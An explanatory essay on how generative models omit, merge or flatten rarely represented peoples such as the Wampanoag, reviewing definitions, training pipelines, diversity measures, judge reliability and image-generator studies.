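# Do generative models erase distinctions between minority groups they rarely see in training?

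## What would it mean for a model to erase a distinction between groups?

Generative models produce text or pictures on request. Developers train them on very large collections of text and images, mostly from the internet, that cover the world's peoples unevenly. A large nation appears in millions of documents, while a people of a few thousand may appear in very few, or mainly in documents that outsiders wrote. Researchers, artists and members of small communities have asked what a model produces when someone requests one of these smaller groups by name. Many suspect that it substitutes generic details for the group's own.

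An image generator asked for a man from the Wampanoag, a Native American nation of southeastern New England, might show him in a long feathered headdress with a tipi behind him. Both belong to peoples of the Great Plains, far to the west. This example is invented, but Entrepreneur's *Indigenous Identity Is Being Misrepresented by AI* reports the same headdresses and tipis when people type only "Native American" into the image generator Midjourney. The mistake is much older than AI. The painter Jean Leon Gerome Ferris showed the Wampanoag at the first Thanksgiving in feathered war bonnets, which they did not wear, as the Northwest Progressive Institute (2011) noted, quoting Wikipedia. A contributor to Smithsonian Magazine's *Thanksgiving from an Indigenous Perspective* (2022) remembers making a feathered headband at elementary school for a costume that looked nothing like Wampanoag clothing.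 The United States recognises 575 tribes, according to Bryan (2026), in *Red, white and blue*, but the photographer Shane Balkowitsch complained in Native Max Magazine's *Native Fashion in AI* that image generators meld what they learn about Native Americans "all into one image".

### Omission, merging and flattening

Omission means that a group never appears in a model's output when the prompt doesn't specify a group. If someone asks for thousands of short stories about a family in Massachusetts and no family is ever Wampanoag, the model omits the Wampanoag. A hundred stories would prove little, since the Wampanoag are a very small share of the state's people. A claim of omission therefore needs a standard for how often the group should appear, and that standard is disputable. Schwöbel and colleagues (2023) compared the probability that a model completes "I am from" with a country's name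 to that country's share of the world's English speakers. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, object that nobody has explained why the standard should be population rather than, for example, the home countries of the model's users.

Merging means that the model gives two different groups the same features, so that the difference between them is lost. In the image of the Wampanoag man in Plains dress, the features of one set of peoples replaced those of another. Merging can also produce a composite that mixes features of several groups and accurately represents none of them. Longreads described pictures of "an Indian person" that combined dress from India with Native American dress, apparently because English uses one word for both. Merging happens in text too, and it can happen there without any false statements. In December 2025 the Technology Policy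 Institute (2026) gave the language model Claude Opus 4.5 a list of tribes, with the Acoma of New Mexico as the sample entry, and asked for a description of each. A hypothetical answer that described both the Acoma and the Hopi only as a Pueblo people with old villages and fine pottery would be accurate, but readers couldn't tell the two groups apart from their descriptions.

Flattening happens within a single group, when a model makes its members seem more alike than they are. American Indian Magazine's *A Closer Look at the Thanksgiving Tale* mentions Wampanoag communities living today at Mashpee, Aquinnah, Assonet, Chappaquiddick and Herring Pond. A model that answered every request with the same solemn elder in correct seventeenth-century Wampanoag clothing would not confuse the Wampanoag with another nation, but it would leave out the children, the people in jeans and whatever distinguishes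 Mashpee from Aquinnah.

A made-up survey shows how much merging and flattening can differ. Two neighbouring peoples, River and Hill, answer a yes-or-no question about family life, and three models then simulate their answers.

| | River people answering yes | Hill people answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 60% | 30% |
| Model that merges | 45% | 45% |
| Model that flattens | 100% | 0% |
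| Model that does both | 100% | 100% |

The merging model keeps plenty of disagreement within each people but loses the difference between them. The flattening model removes all disagreement within each people and greatly exaggerates the gap between them, so it would get a perfect score on a test that measured only whether the two peoples differ. Omission is independent of both errors, since a model could reproduce 60 and 30 exactly whenever someone asked about River or Hill people by name, and never mention Hill people otherwise.

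### Where stereotyping fits

A stereotype attaches a fixed trait to a group. Stereotyping has most in common with flattening. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) argues that flattening is necessary but not sufficient for stereotyping. The paper calls a culture flattened when a model represents it narrowly, and stereotyped when that narrow set consists of recognisable clichés. If every Hill person in a model's stories were a 35-year-old accountant with two cats, the model would have flattened the Hill people but not stereotyped them, because no one holds that stereotype of them.

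A stereotype can merge groups or keep them distinct, depending on whether the groups share it. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) includes pictures of Mexicans in sombreros and Egyptians in the striped headcloth of the pharaohs. These clichés make the two nationalities easy to tell apart. The war bonnet, however, blurs differences between groups because people associate it with hundreds of Native American nations. Evidence of stereotyping is therefore not enough to show whether a model merges groups. Omission is a separate problem too, because a model can hardly stereotype a group in text or pictures that leave it out.

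Some published lists draw these distinctions differently. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) defines erasing a group as failing to recognise its people or attributes, and ranks that as a more extreme form of stereotyping. Interchangeable but accurate entries on the Hopi and the Acoma have no obvious place on that scale. Ghosh and colleagues use another term, exoticism, for over-amplifying some features of a culture at the expense of accurate detail. They distinguish it by its persistence, with the costume staying even when the prompt changes the activity or asks for other clothes.

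### How researchers have classified erasure

"Erasure" is the usual word in the research literature, and it covers several of these failures. Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, took the concept from media studies, where scholars had used it for communities that newspapers and television ignored or caricatured. They divide it into omission, where a culture does not appear at all, and simplification, where only a one-dimensional view of it appears. Simplification covers flattening and much of stereotyping. Neither category is specific to merging, since a culture can look one-dimensional without looking like its neighbour. *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), a study with South Asian participants, raises some of the same concern. Some participants saw Ottoman or Gulf architecture in pictures meant to show Mughal India.

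The closest published match to merging comes from Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*. They write that a system may leave a group unrepresented by not showing it at all or by giving it the symbols of another, typically dominant, group, and they call only the second "erasure". In their definition, the weaker group is absorbed into the stronger. Merging is broader because it also covers cases where a model gives one minority the symbols of another, such as showing the Wampanoag in a Plains headdress, and composites where no single group's symbols replace the others.

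Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, places the variety of a model's outputs on a scale from homogeneous to heterogeneous. Whether sameness is a fault depends on the task. A question about the capital of France should get the same answer every time, and so should a request for dangerous instructions. When the aim is to represent a population fairly, sameness is a failure, which Dhingra divides into erasure and stereotyping. Erasure here means that the group is statistically invisible when the prompt is vague, which is omission. This division also leaves out merging, I suspect because a scale of variety describes one pool of outputs, while merging is a relation between two.

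Liu and colleagues offer a form to fill in rather than another list of types. Anyone who alleges erasure should state six things, and the Wampanoag picture can supply them:

- the target, here the difference between Wampanoag and Plains peoples;
- the object of analysis, which is the picture;
- the base knowledge that the picture ought to reflect, such as what Wampanoag people wore and wear;
- the background conditions, meaning the past pattern that the output should not repeat;
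- a better alternative, perhaps a man in Wampanoag regalia or in a work shirt;
- the de-emphasis, or how the output plays the target down compared with that alternative.

One possible example of the background conditions is the Hollywood tradition that the Cree artist Donita Large blamed for headdress imagery in an AI picture (National Indigenous Times, *Cree artist Donita Large condemns use of AI image in news story*). Liu and colleagues reviewed nine papers on erasure in language technology and found that the papers rarely described the better alternative, so readers often had to infer it. They also found that the papers tended to focus on patterns over many outputs, and urged researchers to consider cases that a single output could establish. A single picture can be enough to show that a model has merged two peoples, if the viewer knows how both dress, but flattening shows only across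 many pictures.

Engelmann and Susser object, more fundamentally, to using accuracy as the standard. They argue that many groups have no stable boundary against which to check a depiction, that it is unclear who has the authority to declare a group misrepresented, and that an accurate depiction can still do harm. They would ask whether a depiction lets people take part in society as equals, a test they draw from the political theorist Nancy Fraser. Their objection seems to me stronger against claims of flattening than against claims of merging. A claim that a model flattens the Wampanoag rests on some estimate of how varied the Wampanoag are, which depends on who counts as Wampanoag. To show merging, it is enough that two peoples differ in some way both would acknowledge. Even so, a model that kept every nation distinct could still demean them all.

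### How developers build a text model and an image model

A text model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens so far. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, therefore describes a language model as a probability distribution over a tree of strings. Each prompt leads to one branch, which contains everything the model could write after that prompt. Merging and flattening are properties of a whole branch, whereas one answer is a single path within it.

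Developers set these probabilities in stages. They first train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers to give a higher probability to the token that comes next. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained as an assistant. Instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning or SFT, continues the training on example requests with good answers. Preference tuning then adjusts the model toward outputs that raters prefer. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the raters' choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score outputs as the raters would. They then adjust the first model to get higher scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

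Each time someone uses the finished model, the software samples one token after another according to the model's probabilities. A temperature setting makes unlikely tokens more or less likely to come up. At a low temperature, even a model with a varied distribution will give nearly the same answer every time, so an apparent loss of variety may come from the setting.

Image generators learn from captioned pictures. In the common diffusion method, developers add random noise to a picture and train the model to remove the noise, using the caption as a guide. To draw something new, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's words. Different starting noise gives a different picture. After this training, developers can tune the model further on selected pictures, or toward pictures that raters prefer or a reward model scores highly. In many commercial systems,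 a language model also rewrites the prompt before the image model starts drawing. Urman and colleagues point out that users usually cannot see this step or switch it off. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) reproduces a rewritten prompt that adds a glowing brass lamp and a patterned cloth to a plain request for a photo of an Indian board game. A language model could add feathers to the prompt for the Wampanoag portrait in the same way.

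Rios-Sialer traces the loss of diversity to several points along this route. The training data already have gaps and biases. Models then reproduce common patterns in the data too often and uncommon ones too rarely. This is one meaning of mode collapse, the concentration of outputs on a few likely answers. Later tuning narrows the range of outputs further.

### What "rarely seen" can mean

A group can be rare in training data because few texts describe it, few of its members wrote any of the texts, few texts are in its language, or few image captions include its name. "Low-resource group" covers all of these, but each must be counted differently, and a group can be rare in one way without being rare in the others.

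American schools retell the Thanksgiving story every year, so texts that mention the Wampanoag may be fairly plentiful, but texts by Wampanoag authors are surely much scarcer. American Indian Magazine describes a Wampanoag girl whose teacher announced that all the Indians had died of plague, though the girl knew from her own family that they had not. A model could see the nation's name thousands of times in stories like the teacher's and learn almost nothing about the living communities.

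A language can have many speakers but little written text. Tens of millions of people speak Darija, the everyday Arabic of Morocco, but much Moroccan writing is in other languages. *The Algorithmic Unconscious* (2026), an argumentative essay, describes a model that in effect converts Darija into Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language that Arab countries share. If that is right, the scarcity of Darija text has produced a kind of merging even though Darija speakers are numerous.

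For image models, the captions matter most. A photograph of a Wampanoag woman captioned "woman at a market" or "Native American woman" teaches the model nothing about the word Wampanoag. A similar problem appeared in the work on cultural artefacts, where Stable Diffusion 3 sometimes drew an unrelated food or building when given only the name of an Indian object. The prompts spelled these names in Roman letters because image models hardly support the local scripts. Too few captioned pictures is a likely explanation, though the respelling may have contributed.

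### The two claims to test

The first claim is that having less training material about a group makes a model's output for that group more like its output for better-covered neighbours. A fair test has to rule out copying of mergers found in the training data. Ferris's painting and the classroom headbands had already merged the Wampanoag with the Plains peoples, and a model that reproduced such material faithfully would merge them too, however much of it there was. The cause would then be the content of the data, and more of the same data would make the merging worse.

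The second claim is that preference tuning worsens the loss. The natural test is to compare one model before and after tuning, with the same sampling settings and the same prompt rewriting, if any. Such comparisons matter because evaluating finished models does not show where in the pipeline cultural erasure enters, as the position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) argues.

The claim about preference tuning also conflates two effects. If tuning concentrates a model's answers on the likeliest few, it flattens groups directly, but whether it merges them depends on which answers those are. If 60% of River people and 30% of Hill people say yes, a model that always gives each group's most common answer would output yes for River and no for Hill, widening the gap between them. If the real figures were 60% and 55%, the model would output yes for both, and a small but real difference would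 disappear.

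## How can merging and flattening be measured?

Researchers test for flattening by comparing a model's outputs for one group with each other, and for merging by comparing its outputs for two groups. They also need to know how much the real groups vary and differ, because members of some groups do agree on many things and some neighbouring groups are very alike. Some standard measures work on free text and pictures, while others need answers that fall into categories or on a scale, such as survey replies.

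### Measures for text and pictures

Before comparing stories or pictures, researchers run each one through an embedding model, which turns it into a list of several hundred numbers. Items with similar content should get similar lists. Each list defines an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Mean pairwise cosine similarity averages this over all pairs of n outputs:

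mean similarity = [2 / n(n − 1)] × Σ cos(xᵢ, xⱼ), over every pair i < j

One test for flattening has a model write a hundred stories about the River people from the earlier example, then averages the similarity between stories across all 4,950 pairs. A high average points to flattening if stories by actual River people have a lower one. A test for merging pairs each River story with each Hill story instead. In *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, Lee and Jeon (2025) used the within-group test on 30-word stories about Black and White men and women.

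An average cosine of 0.62 is hard to interpret by itself. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted a measure from ecology that has more natural units. They start with a table K of the similarity between every two outputs, divide it by n, and calculate its eigenvalues v₁ to vₙ, which describe how the variation divides among independent directions and always add up to 1. Then:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ vᵢ ln vᵢ)

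The score is an effective number of different outputs. A hundred identical stories score 1, and a hundred stories with nothing in common score 100. A set with two copies of one story and two copies of a completely different one has eigenvalues of ½, ½, 0 and 0, so it scores 2.

The Vendi score of one group's outputs measures flattening. To measure merging, one can compare the score of two groups' pooled outputs with their separate scores. Friedman and Dieng prove that if two equally large sets have nothing in common, the pooled score is twice the geometric mean of the separate scores (the square root of their product). If a model produces the same outputs for both groups, pooling adds nothing, so the ratio of the pooled score to that mean runs from 1 for complete merging to 2 for groups that share nothing. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of measures that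 give rare types more or less weight, which is useful for checking whether a minority within the group has vanished.

### Measures for survey answers

Probability of differentiation is the chance that two randomly chosen members of a group differ on some attribute. If pₖ is the share of members in category k:

PD = 1 − Σ pₖ²

A group that splits 60 to 40 on a question has a PD of 1 − 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.48, and a unanimous group has a PD of 0. Lee and Jeon take the measure from 1989 work by the psychologist Patricia Linville and colleagues, but apply it to the model's probabilities for the next token. In most of the six models they tested, stories about Black people were more alike by cosine similarity, as were stories about women, yet PD showed no consistent difference between groups. Both results can hold because a model can spread its probability over several synonyms and still produce the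 same story every time. A PD for flattening should therefore use attributes of the people in the finished stories, such as their jobs.

Dispersion retention compares the spread of answers on a numerical scale:

dispersion retention = σ(model) / σ(real)

σ is the standard deviation, the usual measure of distance from the average. A ratio of 1 means that the spreads match, 0 means that the model gave everyone the same answer, and values above 1 mean that the model's answers are too spread out. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) calculates the ratio separately for each question in each country, using countries as a proxy for cultures, and then averages the results. The ratio measures flattening but does not detect merging.

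Wasserstein-1 distance, or W₁, is the smallest average number of scale points by which one would have to move the model's answers to reproduce the real ones. On a scale with steps of one point:

W₁ = Σₖ |F(model, k) − F(real, k)|

F(k) is the share of answers at or below k. For two lists of equal length, W₁ can be calculated by sorting both and averaging the absolute differences between paired answers. Flattening, merging and a simple shift of everyone's answers all increase W₁, so a large value doesn't show which one occurred. W₁ can also measure merging when it compares the model's answers for one group with its answers for another.

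Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, score differences between groups directly. They ask simulated members of two groups the same question and average how much the answers differ. On an ordered scale with m options:

between-group diversity = average of |y(A) − y(B)| / (m − 1)

If the answer options have no order, a pair scores 1 when its answers differ and 0 when they match. Real respondents from 14 countries had a score of 37.9 after multiplying by 100. The goal is to match that figure, since Zhang and colleagues warn that more diversity is not necessarily more realistic.

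### A worked example

Suppose four members of group A answer a five-point question with 1, 1, 3 and 3, and four members of group B answer 3, 3, 5 and 5. Model 1 outputs 3 for everyone. Model 2 outputs 2 for all of A and 4 for all of B. Model 3 outputs the pooled answers 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 5, 5 for each group.

Every model has a W₁ of 1 for both groups. In group A, for instance, Model 1 changes two 1s to 3s, a two-point error for half the group. Model 2 is off by one point for each person. Half of Model 3's answers would also have to move two points to match the real ones.

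| | Real answers | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W₁ from the real answers, each group | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dispersion retention, each group | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Probability of differentiation, each group | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.625 |
| Vendi score, each group | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.83 |
| Vendi score, groups pooled | 2.83 | 1 | 2 | 2.83 |
| Between-group diversity | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
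| Gap between group means | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

(The Vendi scores here treat equal answers as identical and unequal answers as having nothing in common.)

Model 1 merges and flattens, Model 2 only flattens, and Model 3 only merges. No single measure distinguishes all three. W₁ is the same for all of them, dispersion retention is the same for Models 1 and 2, and the gap between means is the same for Models 1 and 3. Retention and the gap together distinguish the three models, but they would miss a model that swapped the two groups' answers. That model would have a retention of 1 and a gap of the right size, and only its W₁ of 2 would show the error.

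Two rows can mislead. The pooled Vendi score for Model 3 is exactly right, so a researcher who checked only overall variety would find nothing wrong. Model 3 also scores 0.375 on between-group diversity, although it treats the groups identically, because two people drawn from the same varied pool often disagree. Subtracting the average difference between two members of the same group corrects for this. Model 3 then scores 0, the real groups 0.25 and Model 2 0.5, which shows that Model 2 exaggerates the difference between the groups.

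The gap between two groups' means can be zero even when their answers are distributed differently. If everyone in one group answers 3 and another group splits evenly between 1 and 5, both means are 3, but the W₁ distance between the groups is 2.

### Embedding models have blind spots

The survey measures need only the answers, but cosine similarity, and the Vendi score when used on text or pictures, also depend on an embedding model, which has its own biases. *What is in a name?* (2025) found that text-embedding models are highly sensitive to characters' names, so names can change how similar two stories with nearly the same plot appear. If a model wrote one plot for the River and Hill peoples and changed only the names, the embeddings might differ enough to make it look as if the model had distinguished between the two peoples. Replacing the names with placeholders before computing the embeddings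 is a sensible precaution.

Text length also affects the cosine similarity of embeddings, according to *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026). The paper also shows a problem with "centring" embeddings, a common clean-up step that subtracts the average embedding and then rescales. If one set of texts is more typical than the other, this step can create a difference between them in either direction, which is a concern for studies of homogeneity bias.

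The choice of formula also matters. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 measures on series of datasets in which one component of diversity changed at a time: the number of topics, how evenly the texts were spread over them, or how unrelated the topics were. A good measure should rank the datasets in each series by diversity. For mean pairwise distance, the counterpart of mean cosine similarity, the average rank correlation was about half as high on Wikipedia sentences as on simulated data, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. The Vendi score did better, and Graph Entropy did best. No measure responded to only one component, and rankings could change with the embedding model.

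The hardest component to measure was how unrelated the topics were. This is a problem for tests of merging, because merging reduces that component if each people's stories count as a topic. The benchmark used only English Wikipedia sentences, so performance on stories about small peoples could be better or worse.

The embedding model, too, may have been trained on very little text about a low-resource group. It could give nearly identical embeddings to accurate descriptions of Hopi and Acoma pottery, even though a potter from either community would see clear differences. Researchers would then mistake the embedding model's merging for the generative model's. They can check for this by embedding descriptions by members of both communities and testing whether the two sets are distinguishable.

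### Small samples and meaningless variety

Small samples look flatter than they should. If n people answer a question, the PD of their answers is on average (n − 1)/n of its true value, which is 10% too low for ten people and 0.1% too low for a thousand. Multiplying by n/(n − 1) corrects this. The Vendi score can't exceed the number of stories being scored, so a fair comparison needs the same number from each group. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) found that samples below 10,000 could be adequate for similarity functions with a limited number of dimensions, but that the score did not converge with the popular Gaussian function.

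In Ziaei's results, the dispersion retention of the model Qwen 3.5 9B differed greatly between two parts of the same survey. It was 0.97 on a subset of 1,995 answers, about 28 for each country and question, but 0.74 on the other 8,005. Someone who had only the subset would have concluded that the model did hardly any flattening.

The retention of 0.97 is also misleading because answers can be widely spread and still wrong. The model's W₁ on that subset was 1.07, far worse than the 0.60 of a larger model whose retention was only 0.52. A model that picked answers at random would often have a retention above 1. Ziaei checked for this problem when raising the sampling temperature of a fine-tuned Qwen model. For the seven non-Western countries, retention rose from 0.59 to 0.64 but W₁ did not improve, so Ziaei treats the extra spread as noise. Friedman and Dieng likewise say that the Vendi score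 should be used alongside a measure of quality.

Low retention can also result from how a researcher prompts the model. Ziaei gave each model a short profile of a respondent and asked for that person's answer. People with identical profiles still disagree, so even an ideal predictor that gave the average answer for each profile would reach a retention of only about 0.31. A model that makes one best guess per person will therefore give less varied answers than the respondents did. To reach 1, it would need to sample from the range of plausible answers or be given a much richer description of each person.

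Retention is also a poor measure when almost everyone in the real group gives the same answer. In the survey, almost everyone rated family as very important. The models were right about 90% of the time on that question, but their retention was below 0.25 because they missed the few people who answered differently. Ziaei reasonably regards the low score as harmless for that question, but it still lowers the average.

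### Automatic judges that don't know the culture

Generated stories can have the right amount of variety and still get details about a group wrong, such as what its members eat. Only someone who knows the group can check for these errors, but human review is slow and expensive, so researchers often use another language model instead.

In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared five such judges with 19 people from five African communities. Each community rated about 40 illustrated stories about one of its own members living with diabetes, on a scale from 0 to 100. For the Luo of Kenya, the judges' scores correlated closely with the community's, at 0.82 to 0.89. For the AmaXhosa of South Africa, no correlation remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The Xichangana raters in Mozambique gave their stories an average of 24.5, while the judges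 gave them 60 to 69. Two judges scored the stories about the Kikuyu of Kenya roughly 15 points lower than the community did, so no constant correction would work for all five communities.

The human raters also caught merging. Sadza, a Zimbabwean food, appeared in stories about the Kikuyu, the Luo and the AmaXhosa, and members of all three communities independently flagged it. The Portuguese in the Xichangana stories was fluent, but one rater noticed verb forms typical of Brazil. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) warns that linguistic and cultural competence can be independent, so an LLM judge's good grammar is not evidence that it would notice cultural errors such as the misplaced sadza.

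An automated judge can agree with a human about most images and still be useless. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, a study of artefacts from South India and from blind people's lives in Britain, GPT-4o checked 50 generated images of each of six objects against a list of criteria. It agreed with a human checker on 78 to 88% of the images, but most of the images were bad. The human accepted 8% of the pictures of a braille notetaker, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed 92% of the time, compared with 82% for GPT-4o. Such a judge would have agreed with the human more often than GPT-4o did on four of the six objects. GPT-4o was too lenient on five of the six, and it accepted 17% of the pictures of a Keralan racing boat when the human accepted none.

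Agreement can also vary by criterion. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), a Gemini judge and a human annotator scored 1,238 responses on four criteria. Their weighted kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) was 0.83 on one criterion but about 0.1 on two others, where the judge's average scores were roughly ten times the human's.

Judges do much better when the right answer has been written down. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two judges decided whether responses followed a documented cultural norm, and each matched the majority of three annotators 90% of the time, though on only 20 responses. *CURE* (2025) reports strong correlations between its judge and human raters, from 0.72 to 0.81. But of the 78 responses on which the judge and raters disagreed most, 38% involved distinctions between subgroups. A judge can therefore agree well with people on average and still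 be weak at distinguishing subgroups, which a test of merging requires.

### Who should supply the reference

Every measure in the worked example depended on knowing the real answers. A survey may supply them for a nation of millions, but a national survey may reach only a few members of a small people, and often nobody has asked that group comparable questions. Outsiders' descriptions are plentiful, but a model probably learned from similar ones and would do well on a test based on them by repeating what it learned.

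Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, provide evidence for this worry. They asked Americans to answer questions as themselves and to imitate members of other groups, then had four models imitate the same groups. For a question about what life is like for the group, they compared each model's answers with both sets of human answers on six measures, making 24 comparisons per identity. The models were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 18 of the comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see crowds at the border. That answer might well have scored highly if sighted people had written the reference answers. The effect also appeared for White people, in 23 of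 24 comparisons, so it isn't limited to minorities.

Members also know things missing from the usual databases. For *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2025) collected foods, clothes and festivals from the database Wikidata and then from a language model. When they asked people in nine countries for more, they got about 200 good items per topic that were in neither source.

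Members of the group must also decide which differences count. Rios-Sialer argues that diversity means nothing until someone specifies a context, since a set of stories can have a rich vocabulary but only one plot. In the workshops on cultural artefacts, participants repeatedly raised whether a picture preserved the features that distinguish an object from similar ones. One said that without the white cloth and gold border, a Kasavu saree is "just a saree". Blind participants said pictures of guide canes should not show wooden walking sticks, which sighted people use. Criteria like these can be used directly to test for merging. By contrast, GPT-4o's own list of criteria for a braille notetaker required a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person.

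Where a survey is impossible, a realistic minimum is to ask group members to name the features that distinguish them from neighbouring groups and then check a sample of outputs. This can establish merging but not flattening, because a panel of, say, eight people can describe the variety within their community but not how common each variation is.

### When members disagree

Members of a community often disagree about what represents it accurately. Participants in the artefact workshops disagreed on a third of the images. The researchers dropped highly contested criteria, such as whether red reflective tape belongs on a guide cane, and acknowledged that this was a value judgement. When Stepanyan and colleagues checked the language model's less popular suggestions, they instead kept any item that at least one of three local annotators recognised, because a dish can be authentic and still be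 unknown in the next province.

Each rule suits a different test. To test for merging, researchers can keep only the features that nearly everyone accepts, since a few undisputed differences are enough. The same rule would be a mistake when testing for flattening, because disagreements are part of the variety that the model should reproduce, and a reference based on majority votes is itself flattened. Researchers should instead keep each person's answer and compare the whole distribution. The one-in-three rule preserves variety but lets in more errors, so doubtful items should be checked again.

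Low agreement among raters doesn't always mean a real dispute. Ochieng and colleagues measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.81 for the Hausa of Nigeria and 0.33 for the Xichangana, but the Xichangana raters all thought their stories were poor and differed only on how poor. The researchers then brought each community's raters together to discuss the stories they had disagreed on. Raters could point out details that others had missed, and could keep or change their interpretations. This separates oversights from differences of opinion without forcing a consensus.

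Any remaining difference may be between generations or towns within the group. *Jury Duty* (2026) studies judges on questions where cultures differ, such as whether convenience-store food suggests freshness or low quality, and recommends reporting agreement with each of several reference groups separately. Separate reporting would also work within a small people. If Mashpee and Aquinnah Wampanoag disagreed about a portrait, separate scores would show which group's view the model matched, which an average would hide.

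## Do image generators blend small peoples into one generic picture?

Image generators sometimes give one people the features of another, and members of several nations have recognised this error in pictures of their own countries. The studies that report it did not count how often it happens, and most of their cases concern nations of millions. Larger studies have counted a different error, in which a generator dresses people from one country in the same costume whatever they are doing. This error flattens the variety within a country, usually along stereotyped lines, and can happen without the generator confusing one people with another.

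### Neighbours' features in national portraits

The most direct evidence of merging comes from *Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025). The team asked Google's Gemini app for 312 pictures on themes such as breakfast and birthdays, three for each of 13 prompts in each of eight countries. Researchers on the team judged the pictures of their own countries, and 16 outside evaluators from the same countries then rated and discussed them.

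The Kazakh group found Kyrgyz, Chinese, Mongolian, Uzbek, Georgian and Russian elements in pictures of Kazakhstan. One outfit mixed Kazakh, Uzbek and Russian features. South Korean evaluators saw Chinese and Japanese elements in pictures of Korea and found the mixture demeaning or insensitive.

The Swiss group's scores suggest that people easily miss such errors. Gemini drew a person in Switzerland wearing Bavarian lederhosen. Two French-speaking Swiss judges gave the picture 5 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, while the only German-speaking one gave it 1. A panel of only French-speaking Swiss judges would have passed it. Judges who can see the difference must be much harder to find for a people of a few thousand with very similar neighbours.

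Kiden and colleagues describe this confusion as recurrent but don't count the affected pictures. They didn't generate any pictures of Kyrgyz or Uzbek people, so it is unclear whether Gemini would have given Uzbeks the same outfit. The judges knew which country each prompt had named. A stricter test would shuffle unlabelled pictures of Kazakhs, Kyrgyz and Uzbeks and ask people from all three countries to sort them.

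Most of the complaints in the same study were about stereotyped or outdated pictures of the right culture, not about blending. In five of the eight groups, evaluators recognised the clothes as their own culture's but thought them too heavily patterned or out of fashion. Overall, evaluators judged nearly three-quarters of the pictures stereotypical. Irish birthday parties, for example, came with leprechaun hats and shamrocks. Some complaints could fit either problem. Ugandan evaluators objected to rural scenes with grass-thatched huts, and said that Gemini showed only rural and poor parts of the country even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital. We would need pictures of Kenya to tell whether the huts are a cliché about Uganda in particular or part of a generic African village that Gemini would also draw for Kenya.

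South Asian participants had reported a related problem two years earlier. For *AI's Regimes of Representation*, 36 people from Pakistan, India and Bangladesh suggested subjects for 120 prompts, and each then reviewed four pictures for each of four or five prompts. The pictures came from four image generators. Participants described three kinds of failure, including generators defaulting to a dominant culture when asked to depict another culture's subjects. The researchers had reworded prompts that a generator might misread. For example, "A day in Lahore" could produce a picture of daylight, so they asked for people spending their day in Lahore. The remaining errors are therefore more likely to be cultural. However, the researchers say the study was not a systematic evaluation, and four pictures per prompt are too few to estimate how often these errors occur.

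### Peoples within a country

Small peoples appear in this research mostly as anecdotes or under a collective label. A Rohingya man from Myanmar said at one of Kiden and colleagues' workshops that he had tried almost every AI platform, and that even when he described exactly what he wanted, the faces and objects were very different from those of his people. He didn't say whose features appeared instead, so the generators may have been blending the Rohingya with a neighbouring people or failing in a more general way. Other participants wanted generators to indicate when they lack the relevant knowledge. One example was canjeero, a Somali flatbread that a generator might replace with chapati or Ethiopian injera.

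Between March and May 2025, Ghosh and colleagues studied how image generators depict Indigenous Americans and Australians in everyday activities, using Stable Diffusion XL and some pictures from DALL-E 3 for comparison. Adding the word "Indigenous" to a prompt changed the whole scene. Americans at work sat at office desks, while Indigenous Americans worked with sticks in what looked like the countryside. Australians socialised in an apartment, but Indigenous Australians sat on the ground outdoors. Prompts for Parliament showed Americans seated in an official chamber and Indigenous Americans gathered round a fire. Indigenous Americans still wore feathers when the prompt specified caps.

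The researchers based these contrasts on their own reading of the pictures, without a count. All four grew up in India, and they acknowledge that they could not identify details specific to particular peoples. The prompts are a larger problem for the claim that generators merge peoples. A feathered headdress on an "Indigenous American" shows what the generator draws by default for the whole category, not that it confuses the Wampanoag with the Lakota, because the prompt named neither. Ghosh and colleagues also report feathered headgear on Indigenous Australians, which hints at merging across two continents, but they did not compare the two sets of pictures.

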